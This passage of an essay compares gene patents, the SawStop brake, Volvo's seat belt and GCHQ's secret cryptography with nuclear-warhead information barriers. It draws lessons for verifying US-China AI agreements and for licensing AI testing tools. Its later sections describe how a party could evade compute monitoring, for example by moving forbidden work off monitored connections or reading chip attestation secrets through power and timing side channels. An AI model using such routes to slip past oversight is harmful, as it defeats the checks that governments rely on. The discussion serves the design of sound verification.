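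Celera, a company that raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA, sold access to its data under contracts that restricted what customers could do with it. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 per cent, and that the reduction persisted.

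One likely reason for the difference is that a patent publishes the sequence, so scientists can at least read it, while Celera's contracts restricted the data itself. Most owners of gene patents also did not try to stop researchers. The average effect of thousands of gene patents is also weak evidence about the few that an owner enforced as strictly as Myriad did. Even Myriad mostly did not interfere with basic research. In 1999 it agreed to give discounted tests to projects funded by the National Cancer Institute and to make no claim on their discoveries.

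### How the patents ended

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation sued Myriad Genetics in May 2009 on behalf of 20 plaintiffs, including patients, doctors and laboratory directors. A district judge ruled against all 15 challenged patent claims in 2010, and an appeals court restored the nine that covered DNA molecules. According to SCOTUSblog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously on June 13, 2013 that isolating a natural piece of DNA is not enough to make it patentable. DNA that a laboratory has altered into a form not found in nature can still qualify for a patent.

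The court announced its decision shortly after 10.30 am, and by noon two companies had said they were offering BRCA tests. Myriad sued several of the newcomers using other patent claims, but by February 2015 courts had dismissed the cases or Myriad had settled them and promised not to sue again. By May 2022, 43 companies were selling tests that covered many genes linked to breast and related cancers, including BRCA1 and BRCA2.

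The ruling probably hastened a change that was already coming. The first BRCA1 patent would have expired in about 2014, although Myriad held later patents. Cheap sequencing had also made it wasteful to test one or two genes at a time. The medical director of one laboratory told Cook-Deegan and colleagues, "We were going to do it anyway," but admitted that this would have meant expensive litigation.

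Without the patents, several American laboratories would almost certainly have offered BRCA testing from the late 1990s, since nine were already doing so. Judging by genetic tests for colon cancer, early prices would have been similar, but second opinions would have been much easier to get. It is less likely that the test would have gone undeveloped. A federal advisory committee examined ten genetic conditions and concluded that exclusive rights were neither necessary nor sufficient for developing a test.

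Some people think the ruling went too far. One study estimates that a related Supreme Court ruling in 2012 reduced venture capital investment in diagnostics by $9.3 billion over four years. Cook-Deegan and colleagues doubt that the patent rulings explain the fall, because insurers changed how they paid for tests at about the same time and the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos frightened investors. They also note that the number of genetic tests on the market rose from 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000. That count includes many similar products, so it is better evidence of wide availability than of new ideas.

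### The database that outlasted the patents

A laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a BRCA gene must then work out whether it causes cancer, by comparing many patients and their families. Myriad did nearly all the BRCA testing in the United States, so it collected far more data on variants than anyone else. It shared much of this data with a public database until 2004, then largely stopped and treated its records as a trade secret.

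Myriad claimed that only 3 per cent of its tests found a variant it could not interpret, compared with about 20 per cent at most European laboratories. The company was using these figures to sell tests in Europe, but critics accept that the database helped. Cook-Deegan (2013) gives Myriad credit for offering free tests to work out what new variants meant.

However, nobody outside the company could check its interpretations. Doctors and patients had to trust them, and so did the insurers that paid for them. The Supreme Court's ruling did not change this, since it concerned what people could patent and gave nobody a right to see Myriad's records. Cook-Deegan told Levy that databases and trade secrets don't expire as patents do.

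Myriad's new competitors responded by sending their results to ClinVar, a US government database, and to BRCA Exchange, an international one. In 2015, most rare BRCA variants appeared in only one of the five major databases in Europe and the United States, so no laboratory could interpret them well alone. The competitors still competed on price, speed and service. BRCA Exchange held 11,923 variants when it opened in October 2016, fewer than Myriad had, and 72,467 by March 2024. Some doctors and patients also submitted the reports that Myriad had sent them, which rebuilt part of Myriad's database.

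Myriad attacked the quality of the public data. *Myriad study shows discrepancies in Clinvar database for hereditary cancer classification* (Ford, 2017) reports that a study by the company and academic researchers found conflicting classifications for more than 26 per cent of 4,250 BRCA variants. These conflicts are a problem for a doctor advising a patient, but they were visible only because several laboratories had published their opinions. A database with one contributor will have no such conflicts, even if many of its classifications are wrong.

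Myriad eventually began contributing to ClinVar, according to the podcast Demystifying Genetics. It is hard to tell how much of its old collection the company has shared.

### SawStop and the abandoned safety rule

SawStop's brake stops a table saw's blade when the blade touches a person. The blade carries a weak electrical signal, which changes on contact with skin because the human body conducts electricity. The saw then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade within a few milliseconds. The user typically gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

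Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and physicist, invented the system in 1999 and tried to license it to the large saw manufacturers. The talks failed because the manufacturers disliked the royalty and the extra cost of each saw, and worried that selling one safer model would help people who sued them over the others. Gass and his partners founded SawStop to make the saws themselves, and sold the first ones in 2004.

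At that stage, other saws lacked the brake because manufacturers refused to buy the licences that the patents' owner wanted to sell. The patents became an obstacle after Bosch introduced a saw called Reaxx in 2015. It detected skin in a similar way but pulled the blade below the table, leaving the blade undamaged. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents. The commission ruled for SawStop in January 2017, and Bosch withdrew the saw from the American market.

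Meanwhile, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that regulates household products, was considering whether to require such protection on all table saws. It began the process in October 2011 and proposed a rule in May 2017. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule would have allowed a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second. The probe would cover that distance in 3.5 milliseconds, so the saw would have had roughly that long to detect the probe and react. CPSC published a revised proposal in November 2023.

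CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the proposed rule, and it formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025. So federal safety rules do not require the brake, and CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to change that.

CPSC said the withdrawal had "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly" because the rule would have required one company's patented technology. The proposal set a limit on injury and let manufacturers choose the method, but the worry about a monopoly was reasonable because Bosch had used a different method and still lost its case. In 2024, SawStop had tried to address this worry by offering to give the public an important patent if the rule took effect. Opponents replied that the company had many others.

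The National Consumers League, a campaign group that supported the rule, estimates that there are 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, and that they cost society more than $4 billion annually, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. A rule would have prevented only some of these injuries, because it would have applied only to new saws and people keep old ones for decades. Preventing a tenth of the amputations would still have spared 400 people a year.

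If SawStop had licensed its patents to everyone on modest terms, CPSC would have lost its best argument against the rule, and Bosch could have kept selling its saw. Cheap saws might still have lacked a brake, because manufacturers would have had to pay for the parts and most had shown little interest in doing so voluntarily. Without the prospect of a patent, though, Gass might not have spent years developing the system, and the established manufacturers had not produced one themselves. The case supports paying inventors for safety technology, but also shows that a patent can hinder a safety law.

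### Volvo's open patent

In the late 1950s, few cars had seat belts, and those that did usually had a single strap across the hips or chest, which could cause serious injuries in a crash. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt that crossed the chest and hips and fastened at one point beside the seat. Volvo introduced it in 1959. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether to grant a patent because other belts already existed. Bohlin received an American patent on July 10, 1962, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*.

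Volvo let every other carmaker use its three-point seatbelt design for free. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls it an "open patent", meaning that Volvo got the credit for the invention and did not pursue royalties. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Volvo could have charged carmakers in the United States until 1979.

Volvo's own accounts give this decision most of the credit for what followed. Volvo Cars' *debunking 7 myths around safety belts* goes directly from the free patent to the belt's appearance "very soon" in virtually every car. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* repeats in its title the well-known estimate of the lives saved by the belt, but not all of those lives can be credited to the free patent.

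The dates suggest that much of the three-point belt's adoption was due to the law. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* reports that Volvo at first fitted the belt only in cars for its home market, and that by 1963 it was in the front seats of every Volvo and free for competitors to copy. In 1967, Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which claimed that the belt reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 per cent. The study helped persuade the US government to require three-point belts in the front seats of new cars, and other governments did the same. The American requirement took effect in 1968, so American manufacturers had about five years to adopt the free design before they were required to.

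No study appears to have separated the two effects by measuring how many cars had the belt before and after each country's law. Some manufacturers may have adopted the belt early because the patent was free. If Volvo had charged a small royalty, governments would probably still have required belts in the end, because the evidence that they saved lives was so strong. But manufacturers would have complained, as opponents of the table-saw rule did, that the government was forcing them to pay a competitor. The free patent probably did more to make the laws acceptable than to spread the belt without them.

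The federal rule requiring seat belts in new cars did not make people wear them. In 1984, 16 years after that rule, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts.

### Secret cryptography at GCHQ

Older methods of encryption required two people to share a secret key before they could exchange messages, so somebody had to deliver the key safely. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using two related keys. The receiver publishes one, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the other secret to unlock it.

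RSA, the best-known version, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. A toy example uses the primes 3 and 11, which multiply to 33. The receiver publishes the number 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps a second exponent, 7, private. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent, so real systems use primes that are hundreds of digits long.

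James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ described the general idea of public-key cryptography in an internal report in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a variant of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson wrote further reports in 1974 and 1976, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. GCHQ classified all this work.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea in 1976. The Department of Defense profile *Whitfield Diffie* says they did not know about the British research. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced RSA in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, when it began publishing the old papers online. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

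GCHQ's secrecy delayed public knowledge of public-key cryptography by about six years and of RSA by about four. The delay ended because outsiders solved the same problem. By the time GCHQ published its papers, the technology was already protecting card payments on the web, and the disclosure mainly affected who was credited with the invention.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. It was reportedly reluctant to use the method because it wasn't sure the method was foolproof, according to *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on the history of technology. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* adds that the British researchers did not think of digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message and are now as important as the encryption itself. The academics were thinking about businesses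 and private individuals, whose problems differed from an army's.

GCHQ had reason to be cautious, because part of its job was to read other countries' messages and better encryption would make this harder. But it could not stop others from making the same discovery, so secrecy could at most cause a delay.

GCHQ's silence also allowed someone else to get exclusive rights. MIT received an American patent on RSA in 1983, and companies in the United States needed a licence to use the method until 2000. If GCHQ had published Cocks's report in 1973, MIT probably couldn't have obtained such a broad patent, because an inventor can't normally patent something already in print. An organisation that wants to keep a method available to everyone may therefore have to publish it, even if it doesn't intend to charge for it.

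### What carries over to AI tools

Patents will probably matter less for AI assurance tools than they did for genetic tests and saws. In 2014, a year after the Myriad ruling, the Supreme Court decided that a computerised method of reducing financial risk was an abstract idea and could not be patented. Many methods of testing a model would be open to the same objection. Programmers can also often avoid a software patent by writing the tool differently, whereas a laboratory could not test for BRCA mutations without examining the BRCA genes.

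Hidden data is a much closer parallel. A developer with hundreds of millions of users sees rare failures that nobody else does, as Myriad saw rare variants, and it can use them to build better tests than an outsider could. Opening the code of those tests wouldn't remove this advantage, just as the Supreme Court's ruling didn't remove Myriad's. Celera's case suggests that restrictions on data can also harm later research more than patents do.

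The data pooling that weakened Myriad's position would work for some AI data but not all. Publishing a genetic variant doesn't change its effect on patients, so laboratories lost nothing scientifically by sharing. Records of past AI failures also stay useful after publication, though they may contain users' private conversations or instructions that help attackers. Publishing a holdout set, however, would ruin it as a test. Myriad's rivals also had data to contribute from their own patients, while outside assessors of AI models often have no comparable supply.

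AI tools also become obsolete much faster. Myriad controlled BRCA testing for 15 years, and CPSC spent 14 years considering a rule it then abandoned, but AI models saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath in 14 months. At that pace, there is little use in waiting for a patent to expire or for a lawsuit like the one against Myriad to reach the Supreme Court. The pace also limits how long an owner can profit from a particular test. Even hidden data should lose value sooner than Myriad's did, because a BRCA variant means the same today as in 1998, while a record of how an old model failed may not apply to its successors.

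Secrecy about methods will probably not last long either. GCHQ kept its lead for only a few years, even though few academics worked on cryptography at the time. Far more people are working on the same problems in AI, and Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within a year. Even a short delay can help defenders, however.

Independent checks matter more in AI than they did for Myriad's patients, because a developer that tests its own model has a large stake in the result. Myriad had commercial reasons to sell tests but no stake in whether a particular woman carried a mutation. The low demand for second opinions in genetics is therefore a poor guide to how often AI safety tests need repeating.

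The seat belt and the saw brake are also easier cases than some AI tools because a criminal gains nothing from either, so they offer little guidance on whether to publish an automated attacker. For tools with little potential for misuse, though, they suggest that a company that wants its own test to become a legal requirement should settle the licence before a regulator starts drafting. Volvo gave up its royalties and published evidence from thousands of accidents before the American rule took effect. SawStop offered to give up one patent 13 years after CPSC had begun work on its rule, and by then its opponents could cite a lawsuit against Bosch.

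## Why rivals do not trust a verification tool that one of them owns

Carmakers could use Volvo's seat belt design without trusting Volvo, because they made and tested their own belts. But arms inspectors often have to use equipment that the country under inspection has supplied or handled. If that country is breaking the agreement, rigged equipment will hide the violation, and a free licence does not prevent this. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for over thirty years, and researchers who design checks for AI agreements now draw on their work.

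### A device that two rivals must trust

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. The country that owns a warhead, the host, presents a sealed container, and inspectors from the other country must confirm that it holds a real warhead and not a dummy. A warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a good detector could identify one. But the detector's readings would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how its makers arranged it. No host will show a rival this information, and showing it to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

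The proposed solution is an information barrier, a measuring device that processes the readings internally and shows only whether the item passed. The host must be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to pass everything. Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of research no device had met both demands.

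Los Alamos researchers MacArthur, Hauck and Thron write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012) that either demand is fairly easy to meet alone. Meeting both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, since whoever has it last could alter it. They propose that the two countries design the device together and make several identical copies. The host checks all the copies for leaks. The inspectors then choose one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and pull apart.

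Suppose the inspectors randomly choose one of ten copies to use and three to take home, and they always recognise a rigged copy when they dismantle it. The host's best plan is to rig two, which gives it a 13 per cent chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home only sound ones, and a 53 per cent chance of getting caught. Few governments would accept those odds. But random selection is useless if all ten copies share a hidden fault that the inspectors can't recognise. MacArthur and colleagues therefore want neither side to include a "black box", meaning any part that the other side does not fully understand. Their requirements for both the host and the inspectors include simplicity and open design.

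### From radiation to a yes or no

The device that Kütt and Glaser built shows how a barrier works. Gamma rays from the container strike a crystal, and each one produces an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. The device sorts the pulses into 256 energy levels and stops after 262,144 of them, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate. It then holds a spectrum, a count of the rays at each energy. The host needs to hide this spectrum because it depends on the materials in the object, their amounts and their shape.

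The device then merges the 256 levels into 12 broad bins and compares them with a template, an earlier measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. The inspectors could get such an object by picking a warhead at random from a missile. For each bin, the device subtracts the template's count from the new count, squares the difference and divides by the template's count. It adds the 12 results, and the item passes if the total is below an agreed limit.

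Suppose the template has 20,000 counts in one bin. Random variation would typically change the new count by about 141, which adds only 1 to the total. A surplus of 1,500 adds 112.5, enough by itself to fail the item under the limit of 100 that Kütt and Glaser used in their trial. They chose that limit arbitrarily, and real treaty partners would have to negotiate one. A strict limit would fail some genuine warheads over small differences in age or manufacture, and a loose one would make cheating easier.

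The inspectors see only the result, perhaps as a green or red light. This protects the host, but if the result is surprising, the inspectors can't look at the data to find out why.

The template is also secret, and someone has to store it between inspections where the inspectors can't read it and the host can't change it. Some designs avoid templates by testing for an agreed property, such as the presence of a certain kind of plutonium. Others use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, if a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 600 to another, the host could preload them with 700 and 400. A genuine warhead then brings both to 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the original numbers. The preloaded numbers are still secret data inside the instrument. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons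 laboratory, has a newer method called CONFIDANTE that doesn't need preloaded numbers, according to R&D World.

### What Britain and Norway learned

The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier in 2007, the first time a country with nuclear weapons and one without had tried such work together. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a June 2009 trial in which they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland was dismantling a bomb called "Odin", which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

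Each country built a copy of the barrier from the joint design. A green light meant the container held the declared material, and the device erased its data immediately afterwards. The inspectors used it four times while the bomb was being dismantled and got a green light each time. Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

That confidence seems too high. The host supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and the inspectors did not check it for tampering because the exercise only simulated that step. Some of their seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The barrier could also show only that the object contained the right material, not that it was an Odin bomb. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. Seals and cameras can show that the same object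 went in and came out, but not what it was at the start.

Britain hosted a second exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the hosts had constructed the container. They couldn't judge whether the hosts might fool the detector, so they left without a workable inspection plan.

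In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspectors and their hosts disagreed about who should decide whether equipment was genuine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The inspectors had not expected to have to justify their decisions, but the hosts wanted an equal say because a botched check could make an honest country look like a cheat. The inspectors found the hosts' questions controlling, and the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors wanted to cooperate.

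The British and Norwegian team improved its device and in 2012 tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team also wrote the device's software in both an ordinary programming language and low-level code closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which version a suspicious partner could check more easily. In 2015 the team still called the device a research tool. By then it also distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. A treaty between rivals requires confidence even when they do not trust each other.

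### An inspection computer from the 1980s

That kind of confidence is hard to get with modern electronics, because a processor contains billions of transistors and a few of them could form a hidden switch. Designers also often add features until they have a device that "no one really understands completely", as Glaser put it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). One earlier American barrier needed five computers, and another ran Windows XP.

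Glaser's team built its first barrier in 2015. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes it as a cheap platform for other researchers to compare methods, not as a device for inspecting real warheads. Much of its software was open, but the manufacturers kept the details of its processor and the layout of its main circuit board secret.

For the second version, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. The barrier's software takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of text, and anyone can download it along with the plans for the two circuit boards that the team added. The chip's age is a further protection, because its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned to defeat a warhead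 inspection that nobody had yet thought of.

The old computer performed about as well as a modern commercial system. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then repeated the measurements with a weak caesium source added to represent a false warhead. The test clearly separated the two sets, but these were small laboratory samples, and a real warhead would be a harder test. A cheat could also make a new chip that looks like an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to check for such fakes by comparing X-ray images of a chip with the known circuit. Researchers at Sandia suggest another precaution in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, presumably so that no single supplier controls the whole device.

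### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Governments sometimes want their rivals to have a safety device. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, including terrorists who steal it and soldiers who disobey orders. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It had reason to want the Soviet Union to do the same, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

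In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, hoping the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. He explained what they were for, but not how to build or defeat one.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains decisions like this largely by how complicated the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. More advanced safety systems depend on know-how that engineers acquire by working together. Such collaboration requires trust between the two countries' laboratories and may reveal how the weapons work. The United States and Russia had enough trust in 1994 to sign an agreement on exchanging technical information about warhead safety. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also had contacts in the 1990s, but these ended amid accusations of Chinese spying.

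The United States never gave China its nuclear weapon locks. Sanger and Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had worried about revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal, but decided that the law did not allow it to share the locks. Legal limits had also complicated American help to France, an ally. According to the political scientist Richard Ullman, American scientists got around these limits in the 1970s by listening to French weapons scientists describe their plans and indicating when they were on the wrong track.

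Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let the United States disable Pakistani weapons. Changing American law would not have removed that suspicion, because a country can't rely on a lock inside its own weapons unless it can examine every part. The United States could have explained the principle and let Pakistan build its own lock. Pakistan's lock would probably have been worse at first, but it would have made the weapons safer than an American lock that Pakistan refused to install.

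### Checking an agreement on AI

The United States and China have begun to make agreements about AI that may one day need checking. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes by itself, but neither government had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

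Promises of that kind are the hardest to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent today, and that five years of serious work would improve this only slightly. Countries can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think they could within five years. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, including Ding, argue that such checks could let the US and China cooperate on more cross-border risks.

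Most proposals focus on AI chips because inspectors can count them, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a common approach, in which a treaty sets an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors account for everything above it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into confirming that declared computing is what the developer says it is and confirming that there is no undeclared computing. Both sides have to inspect most, but not all, of the tools used for this work.

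| What inspectors need to know | Main tool | Must both sides inspect the tool? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there are secret data centres | Satellite images and intelligence work | No, each country uses its own | Exists |
| Whether known chips are doing undeclared work | Power meters and other sensors | Yes | Needs development |
| Whether the chips ran the declared computation | Devices that record the data passing between chips | Yes | Mostly design |
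| The same, from inside the chip | Security features built into the chip | Yes, including the chip itself | On sale, but not proven against a determined government |
| Whether a model passes agreed tests | Shared test software in a neutral data centre | Yes | Software piloted, neutral centre still a proposal |

Built-in security features are the most developed of the jointly inspected tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that Nvidia's H100 chip has a protected area that can produce attestations, much as Intel's TDX does. But attackers can sometimes work out the contents of such an area from the chip's power use and timing. If researchers break the cryptographic method built into the hardware, the owner has to replace the chip. And if the Chinese government were asked to rely on an American company's chips, it would be in the same position as Pakistan with the American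 lock.

Baker and colleagues want open-source designs for the parts of the chip that secure it, and a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. Kütt and Glaser planned to do this with the 6502, but an AI chip has billions of transistors.

Rivals could also leave the AI chips alone and put a separate device beside them, which both sides can inspect more easily. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one for the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would record the traffic for later checking, and the countries would not have to agree on a processor that both trust. The design is still schematic. Monitoring this traffic is also much harder than inspecting a warhead. The Apple IIe handled about 2,000 gamma rays a second, while a large data centre's connection can carry many billions of bits a second,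 so the device can't be nearly as simple.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) suggests a way for a developer to show inspectors what computing it did last month without letting them read its secrets. The method uses cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints that identify data without revealing it. The hardware makes a fingerprint of the computation as it runs, and the inspectors keep the fingerprint. Later, the developer brings the full record to a neutral data centre that both countries oversee. Software there makes a new fingerprint and compares it with the old one. If they match, the software runs the agreed checks on the record and releases only the results.

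A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record since it was fingerprinted, but not that the record was true when it was made. Both countries therefore have to trust the hardware that makes the fingerprint, so joint inspection of the devices is again necessary. Tests of finished models have a similar initialisation problem, because even if a model passes every test in the neutral data centre, inspectors still need evidence that it is the model the developer uses.

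The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organisations can inspect the same code and then run it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks developers and government institutes could use this method widely now. But these three organisations wanted to cooperate, and Harack warns that such commercial protections might not withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

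Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade checks based on chips or attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors can't establish what certain chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This cruder fallback would be expensive, but checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking what it is computing.

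A tool that can also stop a rival's chips would give whoever controls it enormous power, so joint control matters even if the tool's measurements are perfectly accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve before the tool stops any chips.

### Whether an open design helps a cheat

One objection to this openness is that a cheat can study the design and plan ways to evade it. Someone who knows that Kütt and Glaser's barrier reduces a spectrum to 12 bins could try to build a dummy that matches a warhead in those bins but differs in the details the device discards. A developer who knows which connections inspectors monitor could try to move forbidden work elsewhere.

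This is a real drawback, but keeping the design secret would not avoid it. The host, the party most likely to cheat, has to examine the device thoroughly to be sure that it doesn't leak information, and so will know the design anyway. Secrecy would mainly keep out independent experts, who might have found the weakness in time to fix it.

Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy gets everything except the key. RSA, for example, keeps only the private key secret.

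The British and Norwegian teams used ordinary glitter to apply much the same idea to their seals. The inspectors mixed it into glue, put some on each seal and photographed the pattern. The host had supplied the seals and knew how the method worked, but it could not replace a seal without changing the pattern. The inspectors' random choice among copies of a device gives similar protection, because the host knows the procedure but can't predict which copy they will pick.

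Harack and colleagues list "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for AI agreements. Both sides can read the software that runs a test, but the developer doesn't see the questions beforehand, as with any holdout set. Secrecy also matters because some questions, such as those about biological weapons, might be dangerous in themselves.

Inspectors could use a supposed safety test to extract secrets from the developer's model. The open part of the system can limit this by releasing only a yes or no for each test. A thousand tests can then reveal at most a thousand bits of information, a tiny fraction of a large model. They could still reveal a short secret, such as a password, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many tests to allow and what the tests may cover.

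A more serious weakness of openness is that a cheat may find a flaw first and say nothing. Engineers can correct software in days, but replacing monitoring devices in hundreds of data centres could take years. It is therefore best to look for flaws before the devices are installed, and Baker and colleagues want companies, intelligence agencies and entrants in public contests to attack the designs. If someone finds a flaw after installation, there is a good case for keeping it from the public until engineers can repair it. Both treaty partners should still learn of it at once, because a partner that discovers it later will wonder how long the other has been exploiting it.

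## Licences and ownership rules that keep a tool neutral

Treaty partners may have to take a device apart before they trust it, but users of ordinary testing software can usually just read the code and run it, if the owner lets them. Whether they can rely on that permission depends on the tool's licence, its owner, and the contracts for the products they test.

A licence is an owner's permission to do something that copyright or patent law would otherwise forbid. It can stop the owner from suing users, but it can't make anyone maintain the tool, pay for its servers or give away the next version.

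### What the main licences allow

Inspect and Promptfoo both use the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change, sell or give away the code, even inside a closed product, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The owner therefore can't keep a released version from a rival, but a developer can also improve the tool without sharing the changes.

Programmers use share-alike licences, also called copyleft, to prevent this. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. A company that only runs its changed version in-house has not distributed it, so it does not have to share the code. A related licence, the AGPL, extends the duty to companies that let outsiders use the software over a network. Neither licence would require an AI developer to publish changes it makes to a testing tool for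 use in its own laboratory, where it probably does most of its testing.

Share-alike gives more protection when a project has many copyright owners. Thousands of people own parts of Linux, so a company that wanted to release a closed version would have to get permission from all of them or replace their code. A project loses this protection if it asks contributors to let one company relicense their work, as many company-run projects do.

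The MIT licence does not mention patents, which leaves some doubt about whether an owner could give away code and then demand royalties on a patented method inside it. The Apache 2.0 licence removes that doubt because everyone who contributes code also grants users a free licence to any of their own patents that the contribution needs. Users lose this patent licence if they sue anyone for infringing their patents through the software. The grant can't cover patents owned by someone who never contributed.

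Outsiders' patents are a bigger problem for physical devices, such as monitors for data centres, than for software. When companies agree on a technical standard, the standards body usually asks owners of relevant patents to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. An owner that has made this promise can't simply refuse a competitor, but it can still ask for far too much. In 2010, Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products that used its video and wireless patents. Microsoft estimated that this would come to more than $4 billion a year. In 2013, a federal judge set the fee at about $1.8 million a year. A small testing company could not have afforded the trial. FRAND terms also suit free software badly, because nobody can count the copies and collect a royalty on each.

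In a patent pool, several owners offer a single licence to all their patents. Without a pool, if eight owners each want 3 per cent of the price of a monitoring device, its maker has to negotiate eight licences and pay out 24 per cent of the price. A pool can set one lower fee or charge nothing, as the Open Invention Network does for patents that affect Linux. But owners who expect to earn more alone can stay out, and a patent pool doesn't give access to secret test questions or data.

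A field-of-use restriction limits the purposes for which people may use a tool. The owner of an automated attacker might allow only defensive testing. This gives the owner grounds to sue a company that misuses the tool, though criminals will ignore it. Such a clause can also shut out competitors. In 2023, HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, its program for managing cloud servers, so that nobody could use new versions in a competing product. Other companies copied the last open version and continued it as OpenTofu. The licence for Meta's Llama models also has restrictive terms. Tan and colleagues point out that it is explicitly revocable, so even people who already have a model can't be sure they will keep the right to use it.

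### PhotoDNA, a free tool behind a gate

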